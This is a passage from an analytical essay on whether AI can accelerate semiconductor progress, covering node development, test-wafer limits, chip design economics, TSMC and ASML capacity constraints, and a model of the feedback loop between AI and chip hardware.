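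If AI did all the design research at a tenth of the cost, the industry's research spending would fall by nearly half, because design accounts for 53 percent of it. Bloom and colleagues count design spending in their total, so measured research productivity would rise 1.9-fold, enough to offset between nine and ten years of decline. The industry would save money, but transistor density would grow no faster than before.

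The industry could instead spend the savings on process research. The savings would be about twice what it spends on fabrication, equipment and materials research combined, so that budget could triple. However, the savings would go to companies such as Nvidia and AMD, while TSMC and ASML do much of the process and equipment research. The money would reach TSMC and ASML only if their customers paid more for wafers or funded the research directly. It is also unclear how much faster a foundry could develop a node with three times the money.

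### How a foundry develops a node

The ideas behind a node are often more than a decade old when production starts. Varas and colleagues estimate that a new approach takes an average of 10 to 15 years to get from a research paper to large-scale manufacturing. EUV lithography took almost four decades to reach that stage after the first demonstrations. TSMC's long-term research is on technology 8 to 10 years away, and in 2025 it included carbon nanotube transistors.

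The foundry first has to choose a transistor structure. TSMC's 2 nm node, which entered volume production in 2025, is its first with nanosheet transistors. Their gate, which switches the current, surrounds thin sheets of silicon on all sides, whereas the gate in the older FinFET design covers three sides of an upright fin. The next step, A16, moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

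Engineers then have to work out how to build the structure, layer by layer. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* gives 200 to 500 process steps for nodes of 40 nm and older, and 1,000 to 2,000 for nodes of 16 nm and below. Each step needs a recipe, a set of machine settings. For plasma etching, which uses electrically charged gas to remove material, the recipe sets the pressure, power, temperature and gas flows. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) also lists how often the plasma switches on and off as a setting. Engineers check how deep and fast the etch went, how wide the hole is at different depths and how much of the protective mask is left.

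The materials are part of the problem too. Lithography prints a pattern in photoresist, a light-sensitive film on the wafer. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* explains that the film's chemistry limits which process settings will work, while the needs of mass production limit which chemistry the supplier can use. If the supplier and the foundry each optimised only their own part, the combination could fail.

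Once the whole sequence produces working transistors, most of the effort goes into raising yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves 99.9 percent of dies undamaged, 37 percent survive all of them. At 99.99 percent per step, 90 percent survive. TSMC's 2 nm process moved from establishing a stable sequence to improving yield in 2025, while its successor, A14, was still at the earlier stage.

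### Why test wafers limit learning

An advanced wafer typically takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, so a team that waits for the results of one complete run before starting the next gets about three runs a year. Giving test wafers priority in the factory could raise that to perhaps five or six. Hiring more people to study the results does not add any runs. If a run takes 16 weeks and the analysis another two, an AI system that did the analysis instantly would raise the number of runs per year from 2.9 to 3.3.

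Foundries can start a new batch of wafers every week and give wafers in the same batch different treatments. But if a run takes 16 weeks, 15 more batches have started by the time the first one finishes. In those batches, engineers can use the first batch's results to change only the steps that haven't been done yet.

Engineers can also test a few steps without building the whole chip, which gives results much sooner. They can do most tuning of individual recipes this way. These tests don't reveal every problem, though, because steps affect each other. For example, heat from a late step can alter a layer deposited weeks earlier, and engineers may not discover this until they measure a complete wafer.

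AI could help most by letting engineers learn more from each run. Suppose engineers eliminate 30 percent of the remaining defects after every complete run. After six runs, about 12 percent of the original defects are left. If AI helped them eliminate 50 percent each time, they would reach about the same level in three runs and save a year, even though each run would take just as long.

### Engineers against algorithms

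Lam Research, an American company that makes etching machines, tested how well algorithms choose such experiments. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The players used a simulator because real wafers were too expensive and variable for a fair comparison. They chose 11 settings and got back six measurements, all of which had to meet a target. A random recipe had about a one in 33,000 chance of success.

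Each recipe cost a player $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000 in machine costs. The players included three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience and three junior ones with less than a year. The best senior engineer met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers generally spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of how the settings affect the result to choose a promising experiment, then updates the model with the outcome. Three versions each made 100 attempts, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues let one losing attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

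Combining an engineer with an algorithm worked much better. The engineer ran the early experiments and narrowed the range of settings, and then the algorithm took over. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. Costs were higher with an earlier handover, which gave the algorithm too little guidance, and with a later one, because engineers struggled to meet all six targets at once and the algorithm was better at this fine-tuning.

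This is good evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments, but the savings are small. If a process has 1,000 steps and half of them use plasma, saving $53,000 on each plasma step would save about $27 million in total, or about 0.3 percent of TSMC's annual research spending. Engineers have to retune many recipes several times, so the total savings could be a few times higher.

The experiment also measured cost rather than time. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, and the algorithms tested one. For $10,000, an engineer could run two batches of four recipes, while an algorithm could run five batches of one. If every batch takes a day, the cheaper method could easily be slower. Algorithms can propose several recipes at once, so this disadvantage is specific to the test.

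The result probably understates what AI could do now. The 2023 algorithms contained no knowledge of chemistry and did not use the images of the etched hole that engineers could see. A current language model can draw on extensive information about plasma etching and interpret images, so it might take over some of the early work that needed an expert. A foundry could also train a model on its records of thousands of earlier experiments. However, the system in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* searches within ranges that human engineers specified.

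Similar methods are spreading to other steps. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) applies one to the laser cutting that separates a finished wafer into dies. Four of its authors work for ASM Pacific Technology, an equipment maker.

### Masks, measurements and yield

Nvidia's cuLitho speeds up some mask calculations 57-fold, but the overall gain in practice is much smaller. Electronics360 reports that at TSMC the software improves the cost or cycle time of mask computation by 20 to 50 percent. This may be because GPUs cost more than ordinary processors and parts of the job don't speed up as much. Faster calculations also let engineers try more complicated mask shapes, which can improve yield without making the masks arrive any sooner.

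AI also helps foundries learn more from wafers they have already processed. Measuring every wafer after every step would take too long, so foundries measure a sample. *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023) describes virtual metrology, in which a model estimates the properties of unmeasured wafers using sensor readings from the machine that processed them. Engineers can then notice a drifting machine before it ruins many wafers. However, a model trained on one machine may not work on another that does the same job.

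When yield is low, engineers have to find out which of a thousand or more steps caused it. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* estimates that a full record of one batch of 25 wafers at an advanced node, including defect images, measurements and equipment logs, takes up 300 to 800 gigabytes. Foundries used to keep only samples or averages, so the evidence was often missing. No engineer could read a full record, which makes finding the cause a natural task for AI.

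TSMC says it uses machine learning for yield analysis, process control, virtual metrology and defect inspection, and that it is adding generative AI to find the causes of process variation faster. It gives no figures for the benefit. NVIDIA says TSMC also uses NVIDIA software to simulate transistors and processes. In 2026 TSMC was also exploring a virtual factory called FabTwin, which NVIDIA describes as a way to compare layouts of factory equipment. This could make factories easier to plan without helping to develop better transistors.

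### Can simulation replace test wafers?

Optimists think better simulators and better-chosen experiments could replace many of the wafer runs. Foundries already simulate a new node before making any silicon, and a simulated experiment is far cheaper than a real one. Each simulated etch in Lam's competition took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. An AI system could run millions of simulations, send only the most promising recipes to the factory and use the results to correct the simulator.

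*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI did all the intellectual work at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. This would automate much more than chip design, so the objection that most research on density happens outside design would not apply. But Forethought expects this work to be harder to automate than software research, partly because it requires physical experiments.

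Sceptics reply that a simulator is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. Lam's engineers built theirs from existing data and adjusted it until it reproduced the general pattern of real experiments. An abstract for a talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the simulated data as useful though "not precisely predictive". Such data are good enough for comparing players in a game, but a foundry needs to know whether a particular hole will be a few nanometres too wide.

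More computing power doesn't fully solve this, because some physical quantities are unknown. A simulator needs, for instance, the probability that each kind of particle will stick to each surface, and engineers often have to infer this from wafers they have cut open and photographed. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) tries to calibrate a simulator for deep etching with only a few such images. If methods like this work well, engineers will still need wafers, but they will learn more from each one.

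Kanarik and colleagues expect the shortage of data to persist even with better algorithms. Small interactions between settings start to matter close to the target, and earlier data from other processes contain little information about them. A new node also introduces materials and structures for which the foundry has no data.

AI could speed up process research even if test wafers remain necessary, as the sceptics are probably right to expect. Most changes to a node are adjustments to something the foundry already understands, where simulators work best. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in 2022 and at 2 nm in 2025. If AI halved the number of complete test-wafer runs needed and nothing else held the work up, the gap between nodes could shrink from three years to about one and a half. Nobody has yet shown anything close to that speedup on a real node. New machines would also have to arrive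 at that faster pace, and equipment makers can't test a lithography system without building one.

### How much progress needs a new node?

AI chips can improve without denser transistors. Designers can use number formats with fewer bits, add circuits that do many calculations with one instruction, or put more dies in a package. According to Stanford University, specialised hardware is the only known way to keep increasing computing performance per dollar and per watt. The university's review cites a report by Nvidia that the company's optimisations cut the energy needed for a calculation by a factor of 1,000.

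Nvidia's Bill Dally broke down a similar figure at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. He estimated that the performance of a single Nvidia GPU on trained AI models had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Share of the ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16-fold | 40% |
| More powerful instructions | 12.5-fold | 37% |
| Newer process nodes, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5-fold | 13% |
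| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2-fold | 10% |

The factors multiply, so the last column divides the total by doublings.

Dally's breakdown gives designers a lot of credit for gains that also depended on having more transistors. Nvidia's largest GPU had about 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, and the circuits for the more powerful instructions needed many of the added transistors. This 11-fold increase is 3.5 doublings. Crediting process engineers with all of them, as well as the 2.5-fold gain, would raise their share to nearly half. That would be too much, because some of the increase came from a larger die and the two gains may overlap. Design therefore accounts for at least half of the improvement, and possibly for most of it.

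Nvidia's switch from Hopper to Blackwell chips also improved performance without a new process node. Both generations use versions of TSMC's 5 nm technology, yet the switch produced nearly all of the recent jump in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured. Blackwell joins two large dies in one package and can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia claims up to 50 times better performance for Blackwell Ultra than for Hopper when running AI agents, but that is a best case that depends on the software and on how the chips work together in a rack.

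Some of these gains came from using more silicon and power. Stanford's review notes that the latest AI systems give off ten times as much heat as those of a few years ago, and that joining dies on an interposer raises the cost per transistor. Performance per dollar accounts for the extra silicon, but not fully for the electricity and cooling.

The largest source of past gains, the use of less precise numbers, is also running out. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and two more would leave only one bit. Chip designers can't make this progress alone, because AI developers have to find ways to keep their models accurate with less precise numbers. Skipping zeros in a model's calculations has a limit too, because the model needs some nonzero values.

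Refining an existing node gives useful gains, but much smaller ones than moving to a new node. TSMC (2026) announced N2U, a version of its 2 nm technology that improves the process and the circuit designs together. It will be 3 to 4 percent faster or use 8 to 10 percent less power than the previous version, with only 2 to 3 percent higher density. Production will start in 2028, three years after the first 2 nm chips.

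The third premise is therefore false for transistor density and mostly true, for now, for AI chips. Automating design alone would make research cheaper but wouldn't make transistors smaller. Still, design accounts for more than half of research spending and at least half of the recent gains in AI chip performance, so better design could speed up progress noticeably. How long this lasts depends on whether AI finds new ideas that improve performance as much as shorter number formats did. Such ideas come from architects, whose work AI agents have so far taken over the least. If new ideas become scarce, progress will depend more on new nodes, and therefore on test wafers.

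## Factories, capital and scarce components

TSMC (2026) told investors in January that it could not make enough chips for its AI customers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had asked the big cloud companies whether they would have the electricity to run more chips. They said they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC.

The fourth premise is that better designs increase computing power without having to wait for factories and capital. During a shortage, a new design either gets more computing out of the available wafers, memory and packaging, or uses supplies that would otherwise have gone to another chip.

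### What limits the number of AI chips

New factories are expensive and slow to build. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona and guessed that it would pay for four or more plants, including some for packaging. That is up to $25 billion per plant, close to the $28 billion that TechSpot reported for a factory capable of 2 nm. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production.

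TSMC spent $101 billion on factories and equipment in the three years to 2025. It first budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, then raised that to $60–64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept to the higher budget in October even though sales were growing faster than it had expected. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the October call, TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction, and analysts expected it to spend an average of $75 billion in 2027. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to chip supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit coming in 2028 and 2029.

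The factories also need EUV machines. ASML (2026) expected to have capacity for about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, over 45 percent more than in 2025, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It plans to add 30 percent in 2027, for a total of about 85 machines, and is looking into adding another 30 percent in 2028, for about 110. In October, ASML said that even these increases would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

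Processor manufacturers don't get all of ASML's lithography machines, because memory makers need them too. ASML expected sales of its machines for making memory to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026, compared with more than 25 percent for those used to make advanced processors.

Finished dies then need advanced packaging. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology because TSMC could sell more wafers if another company packaged some of them. TSMC's packaging capacity has been growing quickly, though. Packaging brought in about 8 percent of its revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10 percent in 2025, while total revenue rose 36 percent. Packaging revenue must therefore have grown by about 70 percent, though part of that may be higher prices.

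Memory is also scarce. HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory used in phones and computers. iClarified's *Global DRAM Production Sold Out Through 2027 as AI Demand Tightens Supply* (2026) reported in August that memory makers had already sold all the DRAM and HBM they would make in 2027. In December the market researcher IDC estimated that multiyear supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the memory used for storage (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). Faisal also reports that IDC expects no relief until late 2028.

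So far AI companies have got more memory partly by outbidding other buyers. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives IDC's forecast that smartphone shipments will fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027. AI companies can't keep taking memory from other buyers for long. If half of the memory already goes to AI, taking all the rest would only double AI's supply, and some of the half that IDC counts may belong to other customers with long contracts.

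Electricity limits how many chips companies can use rather than how many they can make. TSMC now sends teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and said in October that the results were good. But Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space. Both could be right, since cloud companies that planned years ahead may have power that a newer company lacks. Operators can avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, as xAI has done.

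### Why supply responds slowly

TSMC could afford to build faster. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in about NT$920 billion in cash, of which it spent NT$443 billion on factories and equipment. It ended the quarter with cash and securities worth $126 billion.

TSMC doesn't build faster partly because it depends on a few suppliers that are already working at full capacity. In July TSMC said it saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, but by October it described the supply of equipment as tight. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reports that customers are eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, says ASML has room to raise its prices. Higher prices determine which customers get the machines, but they increase the number of machines only if ASML and its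 suppliers expand.

TSMC also worries that demand will fade. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. If TSMC writes off a $25 billion factory over five years, the factory costs $5 billion a year even when it stands idle. A shortage, by contrast, mostly hurts TSMC's customers. They can't easily leave. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to adopt another foundry's technology and bring it into volume production.

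Demand is also hard to measure, because customers' honest forecasts can add up to more than the market will buy. As Wei put it, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Suppose three chip companies each hope to sell 100,000 processors to the same data centre, which will buy only 100,000 in total. If all three ask TSMC for enough wafers, TSMC sees demand for 300,000.

TSMC therefore discounts its customers' demand forecasts and builds less capacity than they ask for. Better AI might improve the forecasts, but demand depends on how much people will pay for AI services several years from now, which nobody yet knows.

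In the meantime, TSMC is making better use of its existing sites by converting equipment from 5 nm to 3 nm production, moving work between nodes and closing two old factories to free up space. Wei said in January that AI had helped raise productivity in TSMC's factories by 1 or 2 percent. Such a gain costs almost nothing and comes years sooner than a new factory would, but it is small compared with the shortage.

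### What design adds to the price of a chip

Consultants estimate that designing a 3 nm chip costs about $600 million, which adds $600 to the cost of each processor if the company makes a million of them. Chip companies rarely publish what they pay for parts, so we assume, in round numbers, that a leading AI processor sells for $30,000 and costs $6,000 to make, including $3,000 for memory and $1,000 for packaging.

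On these assumptions, design costs 2 percent of the selling price and 15 percent as much as memory and packaging. A 20 percent rise in the price of memory would cancel the saving from free design. Such a rise is plausible in the present shortage. Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86 percent, meaning its memory costs $14 to make for every $100 of sales.

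The result is completely different at low volumes. The table shows the costs if AI makes design 90 percent cheaper and manufacturing still costs $6,000.

| Processors made | Design cost per processor | After a 90% cut | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $60 | $6 | 1% |
| 1 million | $600 | $60 | 8% |
| 100,000 | $6,000 | $600 | 45% |
| 10,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 | 82% |

Cheaper design therefore lowers Nvidia's costs only slightly, but it greatly helps a company that wants a small number of custom chips. Suppose that company could buy processors for $30,000 each. Designing its own would save $24,000 per processor, but the savings would first have to cover the design cost and a set of masks, say $30 million for the masks. At today's design cost, the company breaks even at about 26,000 processors. With the 90 percent cut, it breaks even at fewer than 4,000.

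This example favors custom chips, because it assumes the company's own processor works as well as the one it could have bought. In practice, a small company would choose a simpler design than a $600 million one, and might pay more for memory than Nvidia does. A respin would require another set of masks, and their cost matters much more when it is spread over only a few thousand chips.

Most of the saving in the example comes from avoiding the seller's profit margin rather than from making chips more cheaply. Even if custom chips add no computing power, the threat of them could force established companies to lower their prices.

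### Could very capable AI speed up manufacturing?

Some people expect AI to overcome these shortages by taking over the engineering and planning at foundries and equipment makers. The argument against this is meant to hold even for an AI system that does all office work at ten times human speed. It goes like this:

1. Advanced chips need EUV machines, and ASML can't quickly make many more, because people still have to polish the mirrors, assemble the machines and test them.

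2. Factories take years to build, because concrete has to harden, crews can't install equipment in an unfinished building, and new machines have to run for weeks to reveal their faults.

3. A new factory reaches a good yield only by processing real wafers, which take months each.

4. AI would speed up the planning and analysis around these steps but not the steps themselves, so the output of chips would grow only a little faster than it does now.

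The claim about EUV machines is partly right. ASML increased its output by more than 45 percent in a year and, according to Hsiao, can add 30 percent in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms. This suggests ASML had room to make more machines once customers committed to buying them, and it could find more with good planning. But growth from 65 machines to 110 in two years is far less than the several-fold increase that a rapid feedback loop between AI and chips would need. AI could also make existing machines more productive. ASML is expanding the upgrades it sells, which could let foundries print more wafers without waiting for new machines.

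Construction times are also less fixed than the argument suggests. In October TSMC announced an extra 3 nm factory in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028. That is at most 20 months after the announcement, compared with the two to three years that Wei usually gives, although TSMC may have begun work earlier. In Arizona, TSMC also has to wait for permits, a delay that isn't set by physical limits. But even if AI halved the building time from two and a half years to one and a quarter, a new factory would still need another year and a half to reach full production, or nearly three years in total.

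The need for real wafers is the most convincing part of the argument, for the same reasons that apply to developing a new node. But a new factory often copies a process that already works elsewhere. TSMC says the defect rate at its first Arizona factory is almost equal to that in Taiwan, so the need to learn from wafers may limit the first factory at a new node more than the fourth.

The conclusion that output would grow only a little faster seems right for the next two or three years, because most of the factories that will produce chips in that period are already under construction. It is much less certain over ten years. By then AI could have helped mirror makers and other suppliers expand, and robots might do some of the building. Higher profits from AI would also give TSMC a reason to take more risk.

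A larger weakness is that the argument counts chips rather than computing power. Suppose chip output would normally grow by 30 percent a year, the rate ASML plans for its machines, and AI raised the growth rate by a quarter, to 37.5 percent. After three years the industry would make about 18 percent more chips than it would have otherwise. A design that did 18 percent more work per chip, with the same materials, would add as much computing power without any new factories.

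### More computing from the same supplies

Designers can ease a wafer shortage by making circuits smaller. OpenAI says its models reduced the area of Jalapeño's matrix engine by 10 percent. If units that shrink this much take up half of a die, the die shrinks by 5 percent, and a wafer holds about 5 percent more dies. An industry growing 30 percent a year would gain as much from about two months of ordinary growth. If a whole processor did 14 percent more work with the same inputs, matching the best result OpenAI reported for any single block of AMD's GPU, the gain would equal six months of growth.

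Changes in architecture could bring larger gains. Storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they take up, so the same supply of HBM can hold twice as many. However, few such reductions are left.

Smaller circuits let a company make more processors only if wafers are what limits its output. If it can get enough wafers for a million processors, enough packaging for 900,000 and enough memory for 800,000, it can make 800,000. A better layout might stretch the wafers to 1.1 million processors, but output would stay the same. To get more computing, the company needs a design that does more work with the same amount of memory.

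A chip design that saves one scarce input can use more of another. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin have compute dies of similar size, made on the same 3 nm process. According to Shan and colleagues, Rubin's die can do 17.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, and the die in Jalapeño's second version 13.4 quadrillion. But Rubin's die uses 900 to 1,150 watts, and Jalapeño's uses 700. On these peak figures, Jalapeño gets about a quarter less computing out of each wafer and up to a quarter more out of each watt. Peak figures don't show how much useful work a chip does, and Jalapeño did better than Rubin per watt in tests with real models, so the true difference per wafer may be smaller. Still, OpenAI's design makes most sense for a company that has more trouble getting electricity than chips.

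Some recent designs have made the shortages worse. TSMC now produces packages with five times the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing packages with 9 and 14 times that area. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 interposers of the present size or 5 of the largest. A processor that uses the largest interposer may be much faster, but it takes up about three times as much packaging capacity, so the total computing power available rises only if it does more than three times as much work.

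Even a design that uses less of everything improves only the chips made after the foundry switches to it. This delay matters less in a fast-growing market. If the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold, as in Epoch AI's data, and operators keep their old chips running, the latest year's chips provide 60 percent of the computing power in use. Making those chips 20 percent more powerful would raise the total by 12 percent.

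### Many custom designs, one supply of wafers

If design becomes cheap, many more companies may want their own AI processors. Making 50,000 chips of each of 20 designs takes about as many wafers as making a million chips of one design. But it also takes 20 sets of masks and 20 rounds of testing, and TSMC's engineers have to support 20 customers instead of one.

Custom chips add to total computing power only if they do more work than the chips they replace. If they take over 10 percent of the wafers and do twice as much work with them as general-purpose processors would, total computing power rises by 10 percent. But custom chips may spend more time idle, because they can't switch to other work. A custom chip that is 1.5 times as fast as a general-purpose processor but busy only half the time does less work than a general-purpose processor that is busy 80 percent of the time.

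Newcomers may also struggle to get wafers. TSMC says it doesn't favour particular customers when capacity is tight, but it now works with customers at least two to three years before production to plan its factories. A start-up that designs a processor in nine months may have to wait even longer for factory capacity, and its memory supplier may already have sold the next year's output. Big customers with long contracts have an advantage regardless of how good their designs are.

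More chip designs mean more demand for wafers, which gives foundries a reason to expand. Custom chips also spread demand over more customers, so TSMC would lose less if one of them cut its orders. Cheaper design could therefore lead to more factories eventually, just as earlier design tools helped to fill the factories of their time. But most of the new capacity that TSMC orders for these customers in early 2027 would not produce chips until 2029 or later.

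The fourth premise is therefore true for designs that do more with the same wafers, packaging, memory and electricity, but not for designs that need more of any scarce component, and cheap design will probably produce many that do. Companies can already use AI to get more from the same components without waiting for a new factory, but the gains they have reported so far are worth a few months of ordinary growth in manufacturing capacity. For computing power to keep multiplying, AI would have to find architectural improvements that yield much more than shrinking a circuit or improving its layout, or the industry would have to build more factories at the speed its suppliers allow.

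## The feedback loop between AI and its hardware

If AI helps design a better chip, AI developers can run more AI on the same budget and use some of it to work on the next chip. The fifth premise is that this gain compounds, with each round of improvement leading to another of at least similar size. This could hold despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity. The fall means that each round takes more work than the last, but the work gets harder slowly, and better chips could quickly multiply the number of AI researchers. The more serious objections are about physical experiments and delays.

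### Three loops with different delays

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the chips, which includes designing them and doing the thinking behind new process nodes and lithography machines. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

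| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Researchers at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold or more |
| Chip technology | Researchers at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar firms | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

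Acceleration here means that doubling the research input more than doubles the output, so each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. Forethought estimates a 75 percent chance of acceleration from the software and chip technology loops together, and a 90 percent chance from all three loops. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots. Any improvement in the robots would then be enough to accelerate growth. But this loop also has the longest delays, so it could be the last to have a significant effect.

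Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, partly because AI developers can collect data on their own work. They have less data on chip research to train on, because chip researchers often learn from experienced colleagues and work at companies that don't develop leading AI models.

The loop Ricursive describes is only part of Forethought's chip technology loop, because it automates design but leaves process and equipment research to people. The odds for design alone should therefore be lower than 65 percent.

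### Why harder research need not stop the loop

A slightly more general version of Bloom and colleagues' equation shows what the loop needs:

*growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)*

As before, A is the level of chip technology, S is research input, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. The new exponent, λ, is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

For growth to stay constant, the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). That happens when λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, so

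*r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S*

This ratio, r, measures the returns to research as the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of research input. In Bloom and colleagues' data, density grew 35 percent a year and research input 6.8 percent, which makes r about 5. Forethought also gives a figure of about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. Both figures describe the history of the same industry, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

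Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on the chips it improves. If the budget for chips stays fixed, doubling the computing per dollar doubles the number of AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

*growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)*

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same condition for AI that does software research.

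With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each doubling of chip performance makes the next one about 15 percent harder but also doubles the number of researchers. By our calculation, progress would get 1.74 times faster with every doubling. If the first doubling took 20 months, close to the recent pace for AI chips, the second would take under 12 and the third under 7. Any number of doublings would fit into four years. No real factory could do this, so the model leaves out something important, but it shows that the historical decline in research productivity is far too slow to stop the loop by itself.

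Research productivity keeps falling in this example, by about 13 percent with each doubling. The loop therefore only requires the supply of researchers to grow faster than the work gets harder, not a reversal of the decline. The industry used to keep up by hiring people, and AI could provide researchers much faster.

The result doesn't depend on r being exactly 5. The other counts of research effort give an r of 7.3 (narrow count), 3.4 (TSMC and the equipment makers) and 2.6 (Intel alone), all well above 1.

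Performance measures give less encouraging estimates of r. Dividing one growth rate by the other works only when growth is steady, but the performance of general-purpose processors grew much more slowly after 2011 than in the eight years before. Applying the full equation to those two periods, with research effort growing 6.8 percent a year and λ at 1, gives an r of only about 0.8. For AI chips, Nvidia's research spending rose 43 percent in its latest financial year, or a little under 40 percent after adjusting for higher pay. Combined with a 49 percent gain in performance per dollar, that gives an r of about 1.2. One year at one fast-growing company is poor evidence, but an r of 5 is probably too high for the kind of progress that AI needs.

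### How much of the research AI has to do

AI can't replace everything that chip companies spend research money on. Forethought acknowledges that returns will be lower if only the thinking that goes into research increases, but it still expects performance to more than double each time that thinking doubles.

A common way to model this is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which inputs can partly replace each other:

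*S = thinking^a × physical inputs^(1−a)*

Physical inputs include test wafers, machines and materials, and a is the share of research input that AI can provide. If a is 0.5, doubling the thinking raises total research input by 41 percent. If physical inputs stay fixed and thinking rises in proportion to A, growth speeds up when

*a × r > 1*

If r is 5, AI would have to provide more than a fifth of research input. That share would rise to about 39 percent with Intel's r of 2.6, and to 83 percent with the 1.2 from Nvidia's figures.

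The share that AI could provide depends on how much research spending goes to people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reports that labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending in US and OECD data. (He is not the Jones who co-wrote with Bloom.) Design accounts for 53 percent of semiconductor research spending, so if labour's share is also two-thirds there, human design work makes up about 35 percent of the total. The table shows our estimates for different shares, assuming that r is 5 and the first doubling takes 20 months.

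| What AI does | Share of research input | Change in pace with each doubling | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human work in chip design | 18% | −1% | 21 months |
| All the human work in chip design | 35% | +11% | 13 months |
| All the human work in chip research | 67% | +38% | 5.5 months |
| Everything, including physical experiments | 100% | +74% | 2 months |

Automating chip design therefore leaves the feedback loop near the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. The loop slows gradually if AI does half the design work and speeds up gradually if AI does all of it. The effect is dramatic only when AI also takes over the thinking in process and equipment research.

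Duplicated effort could slow the loop further, as Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In the equation, constant duplication doesn't change whether growth accelerates, because the historical data fix the ratio of λ to β, but it does change how fast growth accelerates. If AI does all the research and λ is 0.5, progress gets 1.32 times faster with each doubling instead of 1.74 times.

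The threshold would change if duplication got worse as the number of researchers grew. Research effort in the industry doubled about once a decade, which left time to divide up the work and train managers. A feedback loop that doubled research effort in a year might produce many AI researchers with the same few ideas. AI may get better at coordinating research, but the historical data can't show whether it would improve quickly enough.

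### When thinking can't replace experiments

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, enough thinking can make research go arbitrarily fast, even with a fixed supply of test wafers. This is unrealistic because, beyond some point, engineers probably have to test their ideas on real silicon.

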